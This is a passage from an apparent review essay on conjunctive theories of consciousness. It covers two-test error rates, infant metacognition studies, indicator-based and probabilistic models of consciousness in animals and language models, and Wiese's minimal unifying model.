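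*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) argues more generally that lists of conditions are insufficient. It describes a "perfect mirror", a system with a rich, consciousness-like architecture but a replaceable causal history. The paper argues that the architecture is evidence about mechanisms of consciousness, but that a further property, "causal liability", determines whether there is a subject. The distinction is reasonable, but it adds another condition to the list. Someone who doubts that integration and reflection are enough can ask why adding causal liability would be.

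Readers can disagree about whether a list of conditions is meant to be sufficient. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *AI & Consciousness*, describes Dehaene and colleagues' 2017 article as arguing that self-driving cars could be conscious with a few tweaks. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) describes the same article as taking no position on whether its two processes are sufficient.

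The last problem is that the conditions may come from theories that contradict each other. Requiring both a positive Φ and a higher-order representation is consistent, but this conjunctive view is false if IIT is true, because IIT makes higher-order representation unnecessary. It is also false if Rosenthal is right that a higher-order thought is enough. Defenders of the conjunctive view therefore cannot combine the support for the two theories. They can use only the evidence that each condition is necessary, and must reject each theory's claim that its own condition is sufficient.

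### What happens to errors when both tests must be positive

Suppose researchers have two tests for consciousness. Each wrongly classifies 20% of unconscious patients as conscious and misses 10% of conscious ones. Within each group, an error on one test doesn't change the chance of an error on the other.

If researchers require both tests to be positive, they wrongly classify 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of unconscious patients as conscious and miss 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19% of conscious ones. If they accept a positive result on either test, they wrongly classify 1 − (0.8 × 0.8) = 36% of unconscious patients as conscious and miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of conscious ones.

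The table applies these rates to 1,000 unresponsive patients, of whom 200 are conscious.

| Rule | Conscious patients found | Conscious patients missed | Unconscious patients wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One test** | 180 | 20 | 160 |
| **Both tests positive** | 162 | 38 | 32 |
| **Either test positive** | 198 | 2 | 288 |

With one test, 53% of the patients who pass are conscious. Requiring both tests to be positive raises this to 84% but nearly doubles the number of conscious patients missed. Which rule is better depends on how bad each mistake would be. Doctors deciding whether to give pain relief might act on a positive result from either test, since treating someone who feels nothing does less harm than leaving someone in pain.

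Requiring a patient to pass two tests would reduce false positives whatever consciousness is, even if both tests measured integration. But the benefit would shrink if the tests tended to be wrong about the same patients, and there would be none if they always were.

The conjunctive view, which holds that consciousness requires both integration and reflection, gives a different reason for requiring patients to pass a test for each. If the view is correct, the rule is right to classify a patient with only one of these properties as unconscious. If integration alone is enough, the rule misclassifies every conscious patient who lacks reflection, however accurate the tests are.

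### Confidence and error monitoring in infants

If reflection is a necessary condition for consciousness, whether infants meet it depends on the kind of reflection required. Goupil and Kouider (2016), in *Behavioral and Neural Indices of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Preverbal Infants*, note that children give accurate verbal judgements about their own knowledge only from about age three or four. If consciousness required this ability, younger children would have no experiences. Goupil and Kouider looked for simpler forms of metacognition that don't need words.

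In the first experiment, 29 infants aged 18 months watched someone hide a toy in one of two boxes. After a delay of 3 to 12 seconds, the infants pointed to the box where they thought it was. They could then search the chosen box, but the toy was in a pocket they couldn't reach. Infants searched longer when they had pointed to the correct box, although they had received no sign of whether they were right.

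In the second experiment, 22 infants sometimes received a box they could not open. They could ask a parent to open it or reach for the other box. They were more likely to stick with their choice when it was correct. In both experiments, the effect appeared only after the shortest delay, when infants could remember where the toy was.

The third experiment tested 55 infants aged 12 months. A face flashed on the left or right of a screen, followed by a mask. If infants looked towards the correct side and kept looking, the face reappeared there. When the first face had lasted at least 200 milliseconds, infants waited longer for it to reappear after looking to the correct side than after looking to the wrong one. Their brains also produced a larger electrical response after mistakes, similar to the adult error negativity but about 0.3 seconds later. Neither effect appeared for faces too brief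 for the infants to locate.

A simpler explanation is that a strong memory makes infants both more accurate and more persistent, without any judgement about their own choice. Goupil and Kouider reasoned that if so, infants should have searched less after longer delays. They found no overall effect of delay, but with only 29 infants they could have missed a modest one. The brain response is better evidence of error monitoring because it did not depend on how long the infants searched.

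Twenty-month-olds seek help when they forget where a toy is, and somewhat older children also seek help when they are uncertain. *Two-year-olds' visual exploration of response options during memory decisions predicts metamemory monitoring* cites evidence that children of two and a half ask for help more often after a wrong answer than a right one, but cautions that it isn't clear how such behaviour relates to later metacognition. A child may turn to a parent because a task is frustrating, without representing that they have forgotten.

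These findings make it likely that one-year-olds have some metacognition, though Goupil and Kouider suggest that it relies on simple computations and cite similar behaviour in rats. If the list requires only error monitoring, 12-month-olds probably meet that condition. If it requires the thought "I am seeing a face", nobody knows when children first meet it. If integration alone is enough for consciousness, these experiments do not help determine whether infants are conscious.

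### Animals and patients who cannot respond

Researchers face the same choice with animals. According to *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments*, non-human primates and children aged two to three notice when they lack information and look for it, or decline to make a risky choice. In *Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task*, Beran, Decker and colleagues (2012) adapted an animal test for young children. The children judged whether a colour was more pink or more blue, and asked for help most often when the colour was near the midpoint.

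Using the same test on several species makes them easier to compare, but passing it does not always require metacognition. A child or a monkey could learn to ask for help with purplish colours, just as it learns to give one answer for pink and another for blue. If metacognition is one of the necessary conditions for consciousness, whether a monkey counts as conscious could depend on whether it passed the test through metacognition or by learning this response.

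Unresponsive patients show that someone can fail a test for a property and still have it. A person with complete locked-in syndrome is awake and conscious but cannot move even their eyes. They cannot rate their confidence or report an error, so a reflection test that relies on responses will miss every such patient. Doctors who require a positive result on both this test and a brain measure such as the PCI will still miss all of them, even if the brain measure is perfect.

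*From cacophony to hierarchy* therefore distinguishes a test that gives a negative result from one that does not apply. When a test does not apply, its result should not change anyone's confidence. In the example with two tests, doctors would have to ignore the reflection test and rely on the other, which would raise the false positive rate from 4% back to 20%. Someone who accepts the conjunctive view can agree, because the patient may still have reflection that the test cannot detect.

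### Indicators in place of necessary conditions

Several research groups have listed features that theories associate with consciousness, mainly to assess artificial systems. These lists resemble the conjunctive view, but the groups treat the features as evidence of consciousness rather than necessary conditions for it.

Butlin and colleagues list 14 indicators and claim that a system with more of them is a better candidate for consciousness. They explicitly do not endorse the theories' claims about which indicators are necessary or jointly sufficient. A later article, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), likewise uses indicators to adjust how confident one should be that a system is conscious.

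Integration appears on the 2023 list as organised, integrated perceptual representations and as global broadcast. Butlin and colleagues left out Φ because IIT rejects their assumption of computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness.

Reflection also appears in several forms, none of which requires the thought "I am seeing red". One indicator is metacognitive monitoring that distinguishes reliable perceptions from noise. Another is a model of the system's own attention. A third is a model of how the system's outputs affect its inputs, which is part of what a robot needs to track its own arm.

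Simply counting the indicators would be a mistake. Global broadcast entails a form of recurrence that is also on the list, so a system with broadcast automatically has a second indicator. Butlin and colleagues add that some indicators, such as having specialised processes that work in parallel, may be necessary but provide little evidence on their own. By this reasoning, even if integration were necessary, finding it might be only weak evidence of consciousness, because many unconscious systems could have it too.

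### The Digital Consciousness Model

Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, turn this approach into a calculation. Their model uses 206 indicators as evidence for 20 broader features, including integration and self-modelling. Which features matter depends on the "stance". The model includes 13 stances, ranging from scientific theories to informal views such as the idea that a system is conscious if it seems like a person. It calculates a probability of consciousness for each stance and averages the results.

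Under the model's IIT stance, integration counts as strong evidence of consciousness and self-modelling is not used. Under its higher-order theory stance, self-modelling counts as overwhelming evidence and integration is not used. A simplified calculation with only these two stances shows how averaging differs from the conjunctive view. Like the model, it starts from a one in six chance that a system is conscious (odds of 1 to 5). Each finding multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the finding is if the system is conscious than if it isn't. For evidence of these strengths, the ratio for integration is about 6.7 if it is present and 0.3 if it is absent, and the ratio for self-modelling is about 45 if it is present and 0.1 if it is absent.

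| | IIT stance | Higher-order stance | Average | Conjunctive view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both present** | 57% | 90% | 74% | May be conscious |
| **Only integration** | 57% | 2% | 30% | Not conscious |
| **Only self-modelling** | 6% | 90% | 48% | Not conscious |
| **Neither** | 6% | 2% | 4% | Not conscious |

The averages for systems with only one property are well above zero because each stance might be right. A defender of the conjunctive view could ask Shiller and colleagues to add it as another stance, but the current version treats each feature as contributing separately, so it cannot represent two features that matter only in combination. Shiller and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding such combinations in future.

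The model's features also differ from the conditions the theories propose. It defines integration as combining information from several sources into unified representations, which is closer to binding than to Φ. Its self-modelling feature is a representation of the system's own capabilities and states, whereas Rosenthal requires a thought about a particular mental state. A high score from the IIT stance is therefore weak evidence that a proponent of IIT would consider the system conscious.

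Another problem is that indicators can be correlated. If several reflect one underlying ability, the model may count the same evidence more than once. Shiller and colleagues recall Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. They think the model's structure partly limits this double counting, because related indicators have to act through a shared feature.

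For chickens, the probability of consciousness ranged from 0.2 under higher-order theory to 0.82 under embodied agency, the view that controlling a body to achieve goals indicates consciousness. With the stances weighted equally, the overall median was 0.47. Under the conjunctive view, the high scores could not offset the low one. If consciousness requires the kind of reflection described by higher-order theory, and chickens have a 20% chance of possessing it, their chance of being conscious cannot exceed 20%.

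Shiller and colleagues do not endorse these numbers as actual probabilities. The results depend heavily on the starting probability, and only two experts supplied the data on chickens. Even humans scored only 0.85, because the model leaves out the evidence each person has from their own experience. The comparisons are more informative, because whatever the starting probability, the evidence for consciousness was stronger in humans than in chickens, and stronger in chickens than in 2024 language models.

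### A framework with five levels

*From cacophony to hierarchy*, by Shamil Chandaria and colleagues, sorts theories of consciousness into five levels by how detailed a description of a system they need: behaviour, computation, physical cause and effect, the living organism, and the organism in its environment. Integration and self-models are indicators at two of the levels, with different definitions at each.

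| | At the level of computation | At the level of physical cause and effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Integration** | Parts of the system share information widely | Physical components constrain one another |
| **Self-model** | The system represents itself as a single, lasting entity | Some components track and constrain the causes and effects in the rest |

A language model can count as integrated in its computation but not in its physical hardware, because ordinary chips move data between separate memory and processing units in a fixed order. Chandaria and colleagues treat neither integration nor a self-model as necessary or sufficient for consciousness.

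They calculate an overall probability of consciousness by weighting the levels:

P(conscious) = Σ [P(this level is the one that matters) × P(the system has what this level requires)]

The sum runs over the five levels. Chandaria and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a fly and with current language models, as judged by an optimist and a sceptic. The optimist accepts much of the research on how models work inside, including the workspace findings, as evidence that they perform the right computations. The sceptic accepts only that the models can pass conversational tests. The table gives the results for three ways of weighting the levels.

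| | Equal weights | 80% on behaviour and computation | 80% on organism and environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Language model, optimist** | 0.397 | 0.793 | 0.099 |
| **Language model, sceptic** | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| **Fly** | 0.913 | 0.841 | 0.976 |

Chandaria and colleagues summarise the range of probabilities for language models as below 0.01 to about 0.8. This range comes from changing the assumptions, so it is not a margin of error. The optimist and the sceptic interpret the same public evidence differently, and no measurement determined how much weight each level should get. Someone with other assumptions could get a result outside the range.

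The range measures how sensitive the answer is to those assumptions. Changing only the weights moves the optimist's result from 0.099 to 0.793, so learning more about language models would not be enough to settle the question. With equal weights, the optimist's and the sceptic's results still differ by a factor of about 80, and research on how the models work could reduce that difference.

The fly's score shows how far the framework is from the conjunctive view. Chandaria and colleagues invented the list of indicators for illustration and assumed that a fly has integration but no self-model or metacognition. The fly still scores 0.913 because it meets every condition at the level of the living organism and most of those at the level of the environment. If a self-model were necessary, the fly's chance of being conscious would be close to zero.

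### Wiese's minimal model

On the conjunctive view, consciousness requires all of a set of conditions drawn from different theories. Wiese (2020), in *The science of consciousness does not need another theory*, proposes looking for conditions that existing theories share. A "minimal unifying model" would describe at least one necessary feature of consciousness, in general terms that researchers could later make more specific, but would not give sufficient conditions.

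Suppose one theory requires conditions A and C, and another requires B and C. A conjunctive list drawn from both would contain A, B and C, while a minimal model would contain only C. The minimal model is less likely to include a condition that isn't necessary, since it lists one instead of three, but it also excludes fewer systems.

Wiese's candidate for C is information generation, which Ryota Kanai and colleagues proposed in 2019. A system generates information when it stores a compressed version of its input and later uses that version to build a detailed representation that suits its current purpose. For example, a driver might remember the general layout of a junction and later picture it from another direction to plan a turn.

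Kanai and colleagues also considered whether information generation could be sufficient for consciousness. They were prepared to accept that a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data such as images and then reconstructs it, might be conscious. Wiese rejects the claim that information generation is sufficient, because some experiments suggest that people can hold information in working memory unconsciously and because an autoencoder cannot act. Wiese also thinks the claim distracts from what theories of consciousness have in common. Treating information generation as only necessary avoids these objections.

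Wiese treats information generation as necessary for structured experiences, such as seeing objects in a room, but allows that the minimal experiences some meditators describe may not require it.

A minimal model would include neither Φ nor higher-order representation, because higher-order theory does not require Φ and IIT does not require higher-order representation. It might include a weaker kind of integration, since many theories need information from different sources to come together. That would give some support to the conjunctive view's claim that integration is necessary, but not to the claim that Φ is necessary.

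*Bayesian theories of consciousness* proposes a different minimal model from Wiese's, based on how the brain estimates the reliability of its signals and limits the complexity of its models, and presents the two as compatible. If both were right, consciousness would have several necessary conditions, though they would come from assumptions that theories share.

*Methodological issues in consciousness research* questions whether theorists would accept such a compromise, because they disagree about what "consciousness" refers to and because a shared model might explain less than the theories it replaced. Agreement among the theories is also weaker evidence than it seems, since researchers developed most of them to explain the same human experiments. The theories may share a condition because humans meet it, even if other conscious systems would not have to.
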